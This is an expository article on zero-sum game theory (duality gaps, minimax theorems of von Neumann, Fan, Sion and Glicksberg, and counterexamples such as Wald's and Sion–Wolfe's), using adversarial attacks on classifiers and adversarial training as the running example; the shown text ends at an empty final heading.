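# Zero duality gap and pure Nash equilibria in two-player zero-sum games: definitions, and what approximate equilibria guarantee

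## Attackers, defenders and payoffs

A two-player zero-sum game models a contest in which whatever one party gains, the other loses. Examples include chess, two-handed poker, and many problems in economics, statistics and computer science. Much of the theory concerns whether it matters who has to commit first, and whether some pair of choices is stable, meaning that neither party would change its own choice after learning the other's. Another question is what a pair still guarantees when it is stable only up to a small tolerance.

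Machine learning researchers use the same model for attacks on a classifier, a program that sorts inputs such as images into categories. An attacker alters the inputs slightly to cause errors, and a defender chooses the classifier. Neural networks are prone to such errors. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (Kim and Kwon, 2026) lists known cases, including stickers that mislead stop-sign recognition and eyeglasses that defeat face recognition.

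### Strategies and the payoff

A zero-sum game consists of a set $\mathcal{A}$ of strategies for the defender, a set $\mathcal{B}$ of strategies for the attacker, and a payoff function $L$ that assigns a real number $L(a,b)$ to every pair of strategies. The defender picks $a$ to make $L(a,b)$ small, and the attacker picks $b$ to make it large. The payoff is always the defender's loss, so the attacker receives $L(a,b)$ and the defender receives $-L(a,b)$, which sum to zero. Many textbooks put the maximising player first, so formulas copied from them may need the players' roles swapped.

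Holzman (2012), in *Foundations of Non-Cooperative Games*, works through a game with two strategies on each side. In the present notation its payoffs are:

| | Defender plays $a_1$ | Defender plays $a_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker plays $b_1$ | 8 | 3 |
| Attacker plays $b_2$ | 1 | 5 |

A *best response* is a strategy that does as well as possible against one fixed strategy of the opponent. If the attacker plays $b_1$, the defender's best response is $a_2$, with a loss of 3 rather than 8. If the defender plays $a_2$, the attacker's best response is $b_2$, which raises the loss to 5. The *worst-case loss* of a defender strategy is the largest loss that any attacker strategy can inflict on it. This is 8 for $a_1$ and 5 for $a_2$, so a cautious defender would choose $a_2$.

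Each of these is a *pure strategy*, meaning one element of the player's set chosen without randomising. A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over pure strategies. The player draws from it in private, so the opponent may know the probabilities but never the result of the draw. The payoff becomes an expected value. Suppose the defender plays $a_1$ with probability 2/9 and $a_2$ with probability 7/9. The expected loss is $8\cdot\frac{2}{9}+3\cdot\frac{7}{9}=\frac{37}{9}$ against $b_1$ and $1\cdot\frac{2}{9}+5\cdot\frac{7}{9}=\frac{37}{9}$ against $b_2$. The worst-case expected loss is therefore about 4.1, compared with 5 for the best pure strategy.

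Randomising helps the defender here because the attacker gets to respond. It never improves on the best pure reply to a strategy that is already fixed: the expected payoff of a mixture is an average of pure payoffs, and an average cannot beat the best of its terms. (Who commits first can change the outcome for the same reason, which is where the max-min inequality comes in.)

### Why infinite games need infimum and supremum

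With finitely many strategies, some strategy gives the smallest loss and some strategy gives the largest. With infinitely many, a smallest or largest loss may not exist. For example, the numbers 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on get arbitrarily close to 0 but have no smallest member. The *infimum* of a set of numbers is its greatest lower bound, which need not belong to the set. In this example it is 0. The *supremum* is the least upper bound. Every nonempty bounded set of real numbers has both, so the theory of infinite games uses inf and sup where the finite theory uses min and max.

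The difference can leave a player with no best response. *The minimax property in infinite two-person win-lose games* (Holzman, 2023) uses the "larger number game" as a standard counterexample. Each player names a positive integer, and the larger number wins. Suppose the attacker wins ties, and the payoff is 1 when the attacker wins and 0 otherwise. If the defender mixes, naming each $k$ with probability $2^{-k}$, an attacker who names $b$ wins with probability $1-2^{-b}$. This probability increases toward 1 as $b$ grows, so the supremum is 1, but no attacker strategy achieves it.

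An attacker can still come within any tolerance $\delta>0$ of the supremum by choosing a $b$ with $2^{-b}\le\delta$. Approximate notions of equilibrium require only this kind of near-optimality. In general, the worst-case loss of a defender strategy $a$ is $\sup_{b\in\mathcal{B}}L(a,b)$, and the defender looks for a strategy whose worst-case loss is at or near the infimum over $\mathcal{A}$.

In classification games, both players usually have infinitely many strategies, because there are infinitely many ways to draw a boundary and infinitely many places to move a data point. *Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) still defines best responses with min and max, so a best response has to attain the optimum, and its existence needs a proof.

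### Classification under attack

Labelled data consist of pairs $(x,y)$, where $x$ is an input, such as a list of pixel values, and $y$ is its correct label. When the labels are 0 and 1, a classifier that always gives the same label to the same input is determined by its *decision region* $A$, the set of inputs it labels 1. Inputs in the complement $A^c$ get the label 0. A pure strategy of the defender is therefore a choice of $A$.

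Let $w_0$ and $w_1$ be the proportions of inputs with labels 0 and 1, and let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the distributions of inputs with each label. Under the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, the ordinary risk of the region $A$ is its error rate, $w_0\,p_0(A)+w_1\,p_1(A^c)$. The first term is the probability that an input has label 0 and lies inside $A$, and the second is the probability that it has label 1 and lies outside $A$.

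The attacker can move each data point by at most a distance $\varepsilon$, called the *perturbation budget*, and cannot change its label. For images, the budget is a proxy for "too small to notice", and its size depends on how distance is measured. Pinot and colleagues give 0.031 as typical for CIFAR, a collection of small colour photographs, when distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. For Euclidean distance, they give values from 0.4 to 0.8.

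The *adversarial risk* of a classifier is its expected loss when the worst input within the budget replaces each input:

$$R_\varepsilon(A)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sup_{x':\,d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(A,(x',y)\big)\Big].$$

Here $d$ is the distance and $\ell$ the loss on one example. The supremum sits inside the expectation because the attacker treats each point separately. For decision regions the formula has a simple geometric form, which Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, take as a starting point. Write $A^{\oplus\varepsilon}$ for the set of all points within $\varepsilon$ of some point in $A$. An input of class 0 produces an error exactly when the attacker can push it into $A$, that is, when it lies in $A^{\oplus\varepsilon}$. The same reasoning applies to class 1 and the complement, so

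$$R_\varepsilon(A)=w_0\,p_0\big(A^{\oplus\varepsilon}\big)+w_1\,p_1\big((A^c)^{\oplus\varepsilon}\big).$$

The two enlarged sets overlap in a band around the decision boundary, and every data point in that band counts as an error whatever its label. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) uses the same convention, with a penalty of 1 whenever the attacker can move a point into the opposite class. A classifier with no ordinary errors can therefore still have positive adversarial risk. Pydi and Jog note that zero adversarial risk is possible only if the two classes lie at least $2\varepsilon$ apart. Some other definitions, such as "prediction-change" risk, behave differently on this point.

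*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which inputs are positions on a line. Half of the data have label 0 and sit at position 0. The other half have label 1, split evenly between −1 and +1. The attacker can move each point by at most 1. The defender has two classifiers: the first labels inputs below −1/2 as 1, the second labels inputs above 1/2 as 1, and both label all other inputs 0. Without an attack, the first classifier errs only on the points at +1, a quarter of the data. The attacker can make it misclassify the rest by moving the points at 0 to −1 and the points at −1 to 0. Its adversarial risk is therefore 1, and by symmetry so is the second classifier's.

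If the defender chooses between the two classifiers by flipping a fair coin, the attacker must move the points at 0 one way or the other before the coin lands, and fools the defender on them only half the time. The adversarial risk drops to 3/4. But this benefit depends on the defender having only those two classifiers. The empty decision region, which labels every input 0, has an adversarial risk of 1/2 whatever the attacker does, which is lower than the coin flip's and requires no randomness. Results about these games often depend on which strategies the players may choose.

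### Two descriptions of an attack

So far the attacker has moved points. An attack of this kind is a rule that sends each input $x$ with label $y$ to a new position within distance $\varepsilon$. The alternative is to let the attacker replace the data distributions $p_0$ and $p_1$ wholesale by nearby distributions $p_0'$ and $p_1'$. "Nearby" means that one could carry all the probability mass of the old distribution onto the new one without moving any of it further than $\varepsilon$. Mathematicians write this condition as $W_\infty(p_i,p_i')\le\varepsilon$, where $W_\infty$ is the ∞-Wasserstein distance. The payoff is then the ordinary error rate on the altered data:

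$$L\big(A,(p_0',p_1')\big)=w_0\,p_0'(A)+w_1\,p_1'(A^c).$$

The two descriptions usually give the same adversarial risk, under conditions that Pydi and Jog state. The second is often easier to use in proofs because it represents the attack as a single object, and the payoff is linear in that object. Kim and Kwon generalize this by penalizing the attacker for moving mass. A penalty that is zero up to distance $\varepsilon$ and infinite beyond it recovers the ordinary budget.

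Which strategies count as pure depends on how the game is described, so a statement that a classification game has a pure equilibrium means little until one knows the strategy sets. In the example above, suppose the attacker sends half of the points at 0 to the left and half to the right. If the attacker's pure strategies are rules that give each input one destination, this split requires randomizing, because no such rule can separate identical points. If the attacker instead chooses a distribution, the split is a single $p_0'$ and therefore a pure strategy. Kim and Kwon let a classifier assign a probability to each label at each input, so the defender's pure strategies in their game already include classifiers that answer at random.

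### Adversarial training

In practice the defender's strategies are the possible settings of the parameters $\theta$ of a neural network, the numbers that training adjusts. Adversarial training is a standard way of searching for settings that resist attack. Kim and Kwon credit Ian Goodfellow and colleagues with introducing it. The standard form comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, a paper that later work usually cites by its 2018 conference date. They pose the problem

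$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x':\,d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(\theta,(x',y)\big)\Big],$$

which is the minimisation of adversarial risk over the network's parameters. They trace formulations of this type back to Abraham Wald's work in statistics from 1939 onwards, and they acknowledge two papers from 2015 that had already considered versions of it for adversarial training.

The procedure alternates between two steps. First, the trainer holds the parameters fixed and searches for damaging perturbations of a batch of training inputs. The paper uses projected gradient descent, which starts at a random point near each input and repeatedly takes a small step in a direction that raises the loss, moving the result back inside the budget if it falls outside. Second, the trainer replaces the original inputs with the perturbed ones, keeps the correct labels, and adjusts the parameters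 to lower the loss. The trainer then repeats both steps with the next batch, since the new parameters require new perturbations.

For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues ran 40 search steps of size 0.01 within a budget of 0.3. For CIFAR10 they ran 7 steps of size 2 within a budget of 8, on a scale where pixel values go up to 255, which is the same budget as the 0.031 above. The resulting MNIST network classified 98.8% of unaltered test images correctly, and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried. On CIFAR10 the figures were 87.3% and 45.8%. The search may not find the most damaging perturbation, so accuracy measured under attack is an upper bound on accuracy against an ideal attacker.

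The network's size limits the defender's strategy set. In the experiments, small networks that could learn an accurate classifier from unaltered images predicted the same class for every input when trained against the strong attack. Larger networks reached lower adversarial losses.

This procedure also does not match the game with the 0-1 loss. That loss jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary and is flat everywhere else, so its gradient is zero away from the boundary and cannot guide training. Training instead uses a continuous substitute, such as the cross-entropy loss, which grows as the network assigns less probability to the correct label. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) treats this substitution as a fundamental flaw. It argues that, to keep guarantees about actual errors, the defender should minimise an upper bound on the error while the attacker maximises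 a different quantity, so the resulting game is no longer zero-sum.

### The symbols ε and δ

The 
symbols $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ have different meanings in different papers in this area. In work on adversarial training, $\varepsilon$ is normally the attacker's budget, while in general game theory it is normally a tolerance. For example, lecture slides hosted by Fondation Hadamard (2021) call a strategy ε-optimal when it guarantees its player the best achievable level to within $\varepsilon$, and *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (2026) uses the term ε-approximate Nash equilibrium. Mądry and colleagues use $\delta$ for the perturbation itself, and Pinot and colleagues use it for a distance from the decision boundary.

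From here on, $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget and $\delta$ is the tolerance of an approximate equilibrium, as in Pydi and Jog and in Meunier and colleagues. The term "duality gap" also has two meanings. It sometimes refers to a property of a whole game and sometimes, as in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, to a number for one pair of strategies. Below, "duality gap" means the property of the game, and "Nash gap" means the number for a pair of strategies.

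## The max-min inequality and when a value exists

Each player can work out a guarantee before the game starts. A defender who commits to $a$ and lets the attacker see it faces the worst-case loss $\sup_b L(a,b)$. The lowest figure that the defender can reach or approach in this way is the *upper value*. An attacker who commits to $b$ and lets the defender respond secures $\inf_a L(a,b)$, and the highest figure that the attacker can reach or approach is the *lower value*:

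$$\overline V=\inf_{a\in\mathcal A}\,\sup_{b\in\mathcal B}L(a,b),\qquad \underline V=\sup_{b\in\mathcal B}\,\inf_{a\in\mathcal A}L(a,b).$$

For any two strategy sets and any payoff, the lower value never exceeds the upper value. This is the max-min inequality. The proof starts with an arbitrary $a'$ and an arbitrary $b'$.

1. An infimum is at most every member of its set and a supremum is at least every member, so $\inf_a L(a,b')\le L(a',b')\le \sup_b L(a',b)$.
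2. The right-hand side does not involve $b'$, so it bounds the left-hand side for every $b'$ at once: $\underline V\le\sup_b L(a',b)$.
3. This holds for every $a'$, so $\underline V\le\inf_{a'}\sup_b L(a',b)=\overline V$.

The difference $\overline V-\underline V$ is the *duality gap of the game*. It measures the advantage of moving second: the attacker replies to a known $a$ in the upper value, and the defender replies to a known $b$ in the lower value. Aspect and Ewerhart (2026), in *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game*, give the same reading for mixed strategies. When the gap is zero, the common number is the *value* of the game, and the order of play stops mattering. (Whether some pair of strategies is then stable also depends on whether both players can attain the value.)

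### Two small games

Suppose a defender can guard the left or the right, an attacker can attack either side, and the loss is 1 if the attacked side is unguarded.

| | Attack left | Attack right |
|---|---|---|
| Guard left | 0 | 1 |
| Guard right | 1 | 0 |

An attacker who knows which side the defender guards will attack the other, so the upper value is 1. A defender who knows which side will be attacked will guard it, so the lower value is 0. The gap is 1, the largest possible when losses lie between 0 and 1.

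The gap closes when both players can randomise. If the defender guards left with probability $p$, the expected loss is $1-p$ against an attack on the left and $p$ against an attack on the right. The larger of the two is smallest at $p=1/2$, where both equal 1/2, so the defender can hold the expected loss to 1/2. An attacker who chooses a side by flipping a fair coin guarantees an expected loss of 1/2 whatever the defender does, so the value in mixed strategies is 1/2.

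Other games have no gap to close:

| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| $a_2$ | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The worst-case losses of the two rows are 0.3 and 0.6, so the upper value is 0.3. The defender's best replies to the two columns give losses of 0.3 and 0.1, so the lower value is also 0.3. The lowest loss in the table is at $(a_2, b_2)$, but a defender who chooses $a_2$ risks a loss of 0.6.

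Mixed strategies could not have changed that answer. Letting both players mix never raises the upper value, because the defender can still use every pure strategy and the attacker gains nothing by mixing against a known strategy. The same argument with the roles swapped shows that it never lowers the lower value. The two mixed values therefore lie between the two pure ones. In Holzman's game from the previous section, the pure values are 3 and 5. The defender's mixture from that section limits the expected loss to 37/9, and an attacker who plays $b_1$ with probability 4/9 gets 37/9 against either defender strategy, so the mixed value is 37/9.

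### Linear programming and von Neumann's theorem

The term "duality gap" comes from linear programming, the problem of maximising a linear function under linear constraints. von Stengel (2022), in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, sets out the connection. A linear program chooses a vector $x\ge 0$ to maximise $c^\top x$ subject to $Gx\le h$. Its dual chooses $y\ge 0$ to minimise $h^\top y$ subject to $G^\top y\ge c$. Any $x$ and $y$ that satisfy these constraints also satisfy

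$$c^\top x\le y^\top Gx\le h^\top y,$$

which is the weak duality theorem. The duality gap of such a pair is $h^\top y-c^\top x$. The strong duality theorem says that if both programs have feasible solutions, some pair has a gap of zero, and both members of that pair are then optimal.

Both programs come from a single zero-sum game in which one player chooses $y\ge0$ to minimise, and the other chooses $x\ge0$ to maximise, the payoff $c^\top x+y^\top(h-Gx)$. If $x$ violates a constraint, the minimiser can drive the payoff towards $-\infty$ by increasing the weight on that constraint. If $x$ violates none, an optimal choice for the minimiser is $y=0$, which gives $c^\top x$. The lower value of the game is therefore the optimum of the original program. Rewriting the payoff as $h^\top y+(c-G^\top y)^\top x$ shows in the same way that the upper value is the optimum of the dual, so weak duality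 is a case of the max-min inequality. Both meanings of "duality gap" apply here, since one can compare the objective values at a particular $x$ and $y$ or compare the two optimal values.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every game in which each player has finitely many pure strategies has a value in mixed strategies, and that both players have optimal mixed strategies. This is the oldest minimax theorem, and strong duality gives a short proof of it. The proof here adapts von Stengel's version to a defender who picks rows, with $M_{ij}$ as the loss when the defender plays row $i$ and the attacker plays column $j$. Adding a constant to every entry shifts both values by that constant, so we can assume that all entries are positive.

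1. The defender looks for probabilities $p_i$ that minimise a bound $v$ on the loss, subject to $\sum_i p_iM_{ij}\le v$ for every column $j$. Checking the pure columns suffices, because some best reply is always pure.
2. Divide by $v$ and write $x_i=p_i/v$. The constraints become $\sum_i x_iM_{ij}\le1$, and the $x_i$ sum to $1/v$. Minimising $v$ therefore means maximising $\sum_i x_i$ subject to $M^\top x\le \mathbf 1$ and $x\ge0$.
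3. The attacker looks for probabilities $q_j$ that maximise a guaranteed loss $u$, subject to $\sum_j M_{ij}q_j\ge u$ for every row $i$. With $y_j=q_j/u$, this means minimising $\sum_j y_j=1/u$ subject to $My\ge\mathbf 1$ and $y\ge0$.
4. These two programs are dual to each other. Both are feasible, since $x=0$ satisfies the first and any $y$ with large enough entries satisfies the second. By strong duality $1/v=1/u$, so $v=u$.

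In the guarding game, adding 1 to every entry makes the entries 1 and 2. The defender's program maximises $x_1+x_2$ subject to $x_1+2x_2\le1$ and $2x_1+x_2\le1$. The solution is $x_1=x_2=1/3$, so $v=3/2$, and subtracting 1 gives the value 1/2 again. The probabilities $p_i=x_iv$ are both 1/2.

The reverse derivation, from games to linear programs, is harder. According to von Stengel, von Neumann conjectured in 1947 that the two theorems were equivalent. George Dantzig's 1951 proof, the standard one for the reverse direction, needs an extra assumption, and von Stengel gives a corrected proof.

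The conclusion of von Neumann's theorem can fail if either hypothesis is dropped. The guarding game has a gap of 1 in pure strategies, and a game with infinitely many strategies can lack a value even in mixed strategies, as examples below show.

### Convexity and compactness in place of finiteness

In von Neumann's theorem, mixing makes the payoff linear in each player's choice and turns a finite list of strategies into a closed and bounded set of mixtures. Later theorems assume weaker forms of these properties directly, so they also cover games in which nobody randomises. In a common version, which *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Information-Flow Control via Protocol Composition* still credits to von Neumann, a defender minimises the payoff and an attacker maximises it over compact convex sets in finite dimensions. The payoff must be continuous, convex in the defender's choice and concave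 in the attacker's.

A set is *convex* if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. A function is convex if its value at any weighted average of two points is at most the same weighted average of its values there, and concave if it is at least that average. A set is *compact* if any collection of open sets that covers it includes finitely many that already cover it. In finite dimensions, this is equivalent to being closed and bounded. A function $f$ is *lower semicontinuous* if the set where $f\le c$ is closed for every $c$, which lets $f$ drop suddenly at a point but not jump up there. It is *upper semicontinuous* if $-f$ is lower semicontinuous.

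Fan, in *Minimax Theorems*, a report from December 1952, needs compactness on one side only. In the present notation, the hypotheses are:

- The defender's set $\mathcal A$ is compact (and Hausdorff, a mild separation condition that holds wherever there is a distance), and $L(a,b)$ is lower semicontinuous in $a$ for each fixed $b$.
- For any two defender strategies and any weights, some single strategy does at least as well as their weighted average against every $b$.
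- For any two attacker strategies and any weights, some single strategy does at least as well, for the attacker, as their weighted average against every $a$.

The game then has a value, and some defender strategy attains it. The attacker's set needs no notion of distance or limit. The averaging conditions are also weaker than ordinary convexity, because the single strategy need not lie geometrically between the other two.

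To prove that the upper and lower values are equal, take any number $c$ below the upper value. Every defender strategy $a$ then has some attack $b$ with $L(a,b)>c$. For each $b$, the set of strategies $a$ with $L(a,b)>c$ is open by lower semicontinuity, and together these sets cover $\mathcal A$. By compactness, there are finitely many attacks $b_1,\dots,b_m$ such that, whatever the defender plays, at least one of them causes a loss greater than $c$. The averaging condition on the defender's side then gives fixed weights under which the average loss over $b_1,\dots,b_m$ is at least $c$ for every $a$. (This step is essentially von Neumann's theorem, and one can prove it by separating two convex sets with a hyperplane.) By the condition on the attacker's side, some single attack $b_0$ causes at least this average loss for every $a$, so the lower value is at least $c$. Since $c$ could be any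 number below the upper value, the two values are equal.

It follows that a game with a bounded payoff has a value in mixed strategies if just one player has finitely many pure strategies. If that player is the defender, the set of mixtures is compact and the expected loss is linear in the mixture, whatever the attacker's set and however irregular the payoff. Aspect and Ewerhart cite a 1958 theorem by J. E. L. Peck for this result. It applies to the earlier example from Meunier and colleagues, where the defender has two classifiers on a line. An attack that moves half the points at 0 in each direction and the outer points to 0 forces a loss of 3/4 against either classifier. The defender can limit the loss to 3/4 by choosing between the classifiers with a coin flip, so the value is 3/4.

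If the payoff is not convex in the minimiser's choice and concave in the maximiser's, a gap can appear even in smooth games. Suppose the defender chooses $a$ to minimise $L(a,b)=(a-b)^2$ and the attacker chooses $b$ to maximise it, both from $[0,1]$. A defender who moves second matches the attacker exactly, so the lower value is 0. A defender who moves first does best at $a=1/2$, and the attacker then gets 1/4 by choosing 0 or 1, so the upper value is 1/4. The payoff is continuous and both sets are compact and convex, but the payoff is convex in $b$ rather than concave. If the attacker chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability, the expected loss is $\tfrac12a^2+\tfrac12(1-a)^2$, which is at least 1/4 for every $a$. Letting the attacker randomise therefore closes the gap. The defender does not need to randomise because the payoff is already convex in $a$.

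Compactness matters too. Let both players choose non-negative numbers, with $L(a,b)=b-a$. The payoff is linear in both variables, but the second mover can choose a number that exceeds the first mover's by any amount, so the lower value is $-\infty$ and the upper value is $+\infty$. This game corresponds to a linear program that is infeasible, as is its dual, which is why strong duality has a feasibility condition.

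*On General Minimax Theorems* (Sion, 1958) weakens the convexity assumption in another way. A function is *quasi-convex* if, for every $c$, the set where it is at most $c$ is convex. Along any line, such a function can fall and then rise, with flat stretches or jumps, but it cannot rise and then fall. For example, $\sqrt{|x|}$ is quasi-convex but not convex. A function is *quasi-concave* if its negative is quasi-convex. Sion's theorem says that *a value exists if both strategy sets are convex, at least one is compact, and the payoff is quasi-convex and lower semicontinuous in the defender's choice and quasi-concave and upper semicontinuous in the attacker's*.

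Sion's theorem weakens the convexity condition but requires semicontinuity in both variables, and Sion gives a counterexample showing that semicontinuity in one is not enough. Both players choose numbers in $[0,1]$. The loss is 0 if the attacker chooses $b<1/2$ and the defender chooses $a=0$, or if $b\ge1/2$ and $a=1$. Otherwise it is 1. This is close to the guarding game with intermediate positions added. Choosing $a=0$ guards one half of the interval, $a=1$ guards the other, and anything in between guards nothing. The added positions make the strategy sets convex and leave the loss quasi-convex in $a$ and quasi-concave in $b$, yet the max-min is still 0 and the min-max is still 1. The only condition that fails is upper semicontinuity in $b$ at $a=1$, where the loss drops from 1 to 0 as $b$ reaches 1/2 from below. Fan's theorem does not apply either, because no single position does as well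 against every $b$ as an even mixture of $a=0$ and $a=1$.

Quasi-convexity also has the practical weakness that sums do not preserve it. The functions $\sqrt{|x|}$ and $\sqrt{|x-1|}$ are both quasi-convex, but their sum is not, because it equals 1 at $x=0$ and $x=1$ and about 1.41 at $x=1/2$. A loss averaged over many data points can therefore fail to be quasi-convex even if the loss on each point is quasi-convex.

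### Mixed strategies over infinite sets

In infinite games, as in finite ones, mixed strategies make the expected payoff linear in each player's strategy, but compactness and continuity must still be assumed. Glicksberg (1952), in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*, proves that a game with compact Hausdorff sets of pure strategies and a continuous payoff has a value in mixed strategies, and that both players have optimal mixed strategies. The payoff need not be convex in the pure strategies. Mixed strategies here are probability measures, which may spread over infinitely many points.

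The hypotheses play roles similar to those in Fan's theorem. Because the sets of pure strategies are compact, the sets of probability measures on them are also compact, where convergence of measures means that the averages of continuous functions converge. Because the payoff is continuous, the expected payoff is then continuous too. Glicksberg's proof maps each pair of mixed strategies to the set of best replies and uses an extension of Kakutani's fixed point theorem to show that some pair is among the best replies to itself. The argument also covers games that are not zero-sum.

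A weaker condition than continuity is enough to guarantee a value. Suppose that the defender's pure strategies form a compact metric space and that the bounded payoff is lower semicontinuous in $a$ for each $b$. The expected loss is then lower semicontinuous in the defender's mixed strategy, and Fan's theorem gives a value that the defender can attain, though the attacker may only be able to approach it. *All Games Have Equilibria* (Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe, 2026) credits a 1950 work by Glicksberg with showing that semicontinuous games of this sort can have an approximate equilibrium for every positive tolerance but no exact equilibrium.

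### Games with no value in mixed strategies

Abraham Wald's 1945 game shows that without compactness a game may have no value, even when the players randomise. It is the "larger number game" of the previous section with a symmetric rule for ties. The loss is 1 if the attacker wins, 0 for a tie and −1 if the defender wins. For any probabilities the defender commits to and any $\delta>0$, some integer $N$ exceeds the defender's number with probability at least $1-\delta$. An attacker who names $N$ gets at least $1-2\delta$. The upper value is therefore 1, and by symmetry the lower value is −1. This gap is the whole range of the payoff, so randomising does not narrow it.

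If the rules cap the defender's integers at 1000 and leave the attacker free, Fan's theorem applies and the value is 1, because the attacker can name 1001. If they cap only the attacker, the value is −1. It is debatable whether either value solves the original game. In games whose only outcomes are winning and losing, this kind of outbidding is essentially the only obstacle to having a value. As Aspect and Ewerhart report, Holzman showed that such a game and all its subgames have values in mixed strategies if and only if none of the subgames is a copy of a larger number game.

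Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe published a more surprising example in 1957, in which both strategy sets are the interval $[0,1]$ and hence compact. With the attacker choosing $b$ and the defender choosing $a$, the payoff is

$$L(a,b)=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if } b<a<b+\tfrac12,\\ 0 & \text{if } a=b \text{ or } a=b+\tfrac12,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Khan and colleagues describe the game in military terms. Each player divides one unit of force between two battlefields, and $a$ and $b$ are the amounts sent to the first. The defender already has an extra half unit on the second. The larger force on each battlefield wins it. The payoff is −1 if the defender wins both, 1 if each player wins one, and 0 if one battlefield is tied.

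Aspect and Ewerhart give the two values in mixed strategies as $\underline V=1/3$ and $\overline V=3/7$, a gap of $2/21$, or about 0.095. The attacker guarantees 1/3 by playing 0 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3. The defender limits the loss to 3/7 by playing 1/4, 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7.

To see that no defender mixture does better than 3/7, consider three replies by an attacker who moves second: 0, a number just under 1/2, and 1. The table gives the payoff of each reply against each region of the defender's choices, and the last row averages these payoffs with the weights shown.

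| Attacker's reply | $a=0$ | $0<a<\frac12$ | $a=\frac12$ | $\frac12<a<1$ | $a=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b=0$ (weight 2/7) | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $b$ just under 1/2 (weight 1/7) | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| $b=1$ (weight 4/7) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted average | 5/7 | 3/7 | 3/7 | 5/7 | 3/7 |

No column averages less than 3/7, so against any defender mixture at least one of the three replies earns at least 3/7 or comes arbitrarily close to it. The middle reply's payoffs are right only if $b$ is closer to 1/2 than nearly all of the defender's choices below 1/2. The attacker can arrange this only by moving second, after seeing the defender's probabilities. When the defender moves second, the defender has the advantage. Replies just under 1/2 and at 1, with weights 1/3 and 2/3, average at most 1/3 against every $b$. Both players want to be the one closest to 1/2 from below, as in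 the larger number game, but here their choices lie in a bounded interval.

The game satisfies every hypothesis of Glicksberg's theorem except continuity. Its payoff is neither upper nor lower semicontinuous, because the payoff of 0 on the lines $a=b$ and $a=b+1/2$ lies between the payoffs on either side. Changing it to −1 on both lines makes the payoff lower semicontinuous, changing it to 1 makes it upper semicontinuous, and either change gives the game a value. Aspect and Ewerhart replace the constant 1/2 in the payoff with a parameter $\alpha$, and find that the game has a value of 1/3 for every $\alpha$ between 1/2 and 1 and a value of 1/2 for every $\alpha$ between 1/3 and 1/2. They find that the value disappears only when $\alpha$ is exactly 1/2.

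The same paper shows that a value computed by discretising an infinite game need not even be a bound for the original, at least when the payoff jumps. If both players must choose from an evenly spaced grid, the game is finite and so has a value. With an even number of steps, this value is 2/5, which lies between the two values of the infinite game. With an odd number of steps, no pair of grid points lies on the line $a=b+1/2$, and the value depends on how the payoff is adjusted near that line. The paper's four versions give 3/7, 2/5, 1/3 and 1/2. These numbers do not change as the grid gets finer, and 1/2 is above the infinite game's upper value.

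Khan and colleagues prove that every game with bounded payoffs has an equilibrium if mixed strategies only need to be *finitely additive*, meaning that probabilities add up for finitely many disjoint events but not necessarily for infinitely many. A player of Wald's game can then give each integer probability 0 and the set of all integers probability 1, which amounts to naming a number beyond any given integer. If both players do this, the expected payoff is not determined, so Wald's game has equilibria with every payoff from −1 to 1. In the Sion–Wolfe game, Khan and colleagues find equilibria with payoffs 0.4 and 1/3, depending on which finite games one takes the infinite game to represent. They conclude that a single value for every zero-sum game is a mistaken preconception. Aspect and Ewerhart say that such approaches modify the game and do not solve the original. Their view seems more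 useful to a defender who wants one number as a guarantee, since an equilibrium whose payoff could be anything from −1 to 1 guarantees very little.

### Why network weights fall outside Sion's theorem

In adversarial training, where the defender chooses a network's weights $\theta$, the hypotheses fail on the defender's side. They hold on the attacker's side because the expected loss is linear, and therefore concave, in the distribution of altered data.

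A network with one hidden unit is enough to show this. Let it give the input $x$ the score $v\tanh(wx)$, where $v$ and $w$ are weights and a positive score means class 1. Suppose the data are the input 1 with class 1 and the input −1 with class 0. At $(v,w)=(3,3)$ the cross-entropy loss is about 0.05 on both points. The loss is the same at $(-3,-3)$ because the two sign changes cancel, so the network computes the same function. At the midpoint $(0,0)$, every score is 0 and the loss is $\ln 2$, about 0.69. The set of weights with loss at most 0.1 contains $(3,3)$ and $(-3,-3)$ but not their midpoint, so the set is not convex and the loss is not quasi-convex. Larger networks have many more such symmetries. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves the function unchanged, but averaging the original and swapped weights usually gives a different and worse network.

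If a training problem does not meet Sion's conditions, we cannot use the theorem to show that its duality gap is zero. The gap may still be zero for other reasons, because the conditions are sufficient for a value but not necessary.

Two changes to the game can restore a minimax theorem. The first change lets the defender randomise over networks. If the weights stay within a closed bounded set, the training set is finite and the loss is continuous, Glicksberg's theorem gives a value in mixed strategies. But the procedure of Mądry and colleagues returns a single network, and the best single network may have a higher worst-case loss than the best random choice among several. The second change lets the defender choose the scores at every input freely instead of through weights. This restores convexity because cross-entropy is convex in the scores, although a real network can only approximate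 an arbitrary choice of scores. Games with the 0-1 loss and decision regions start with neither convexity nor continuity, since no region lies halfway between two others, and they need their own minimax theorems.

### What a value leaves open

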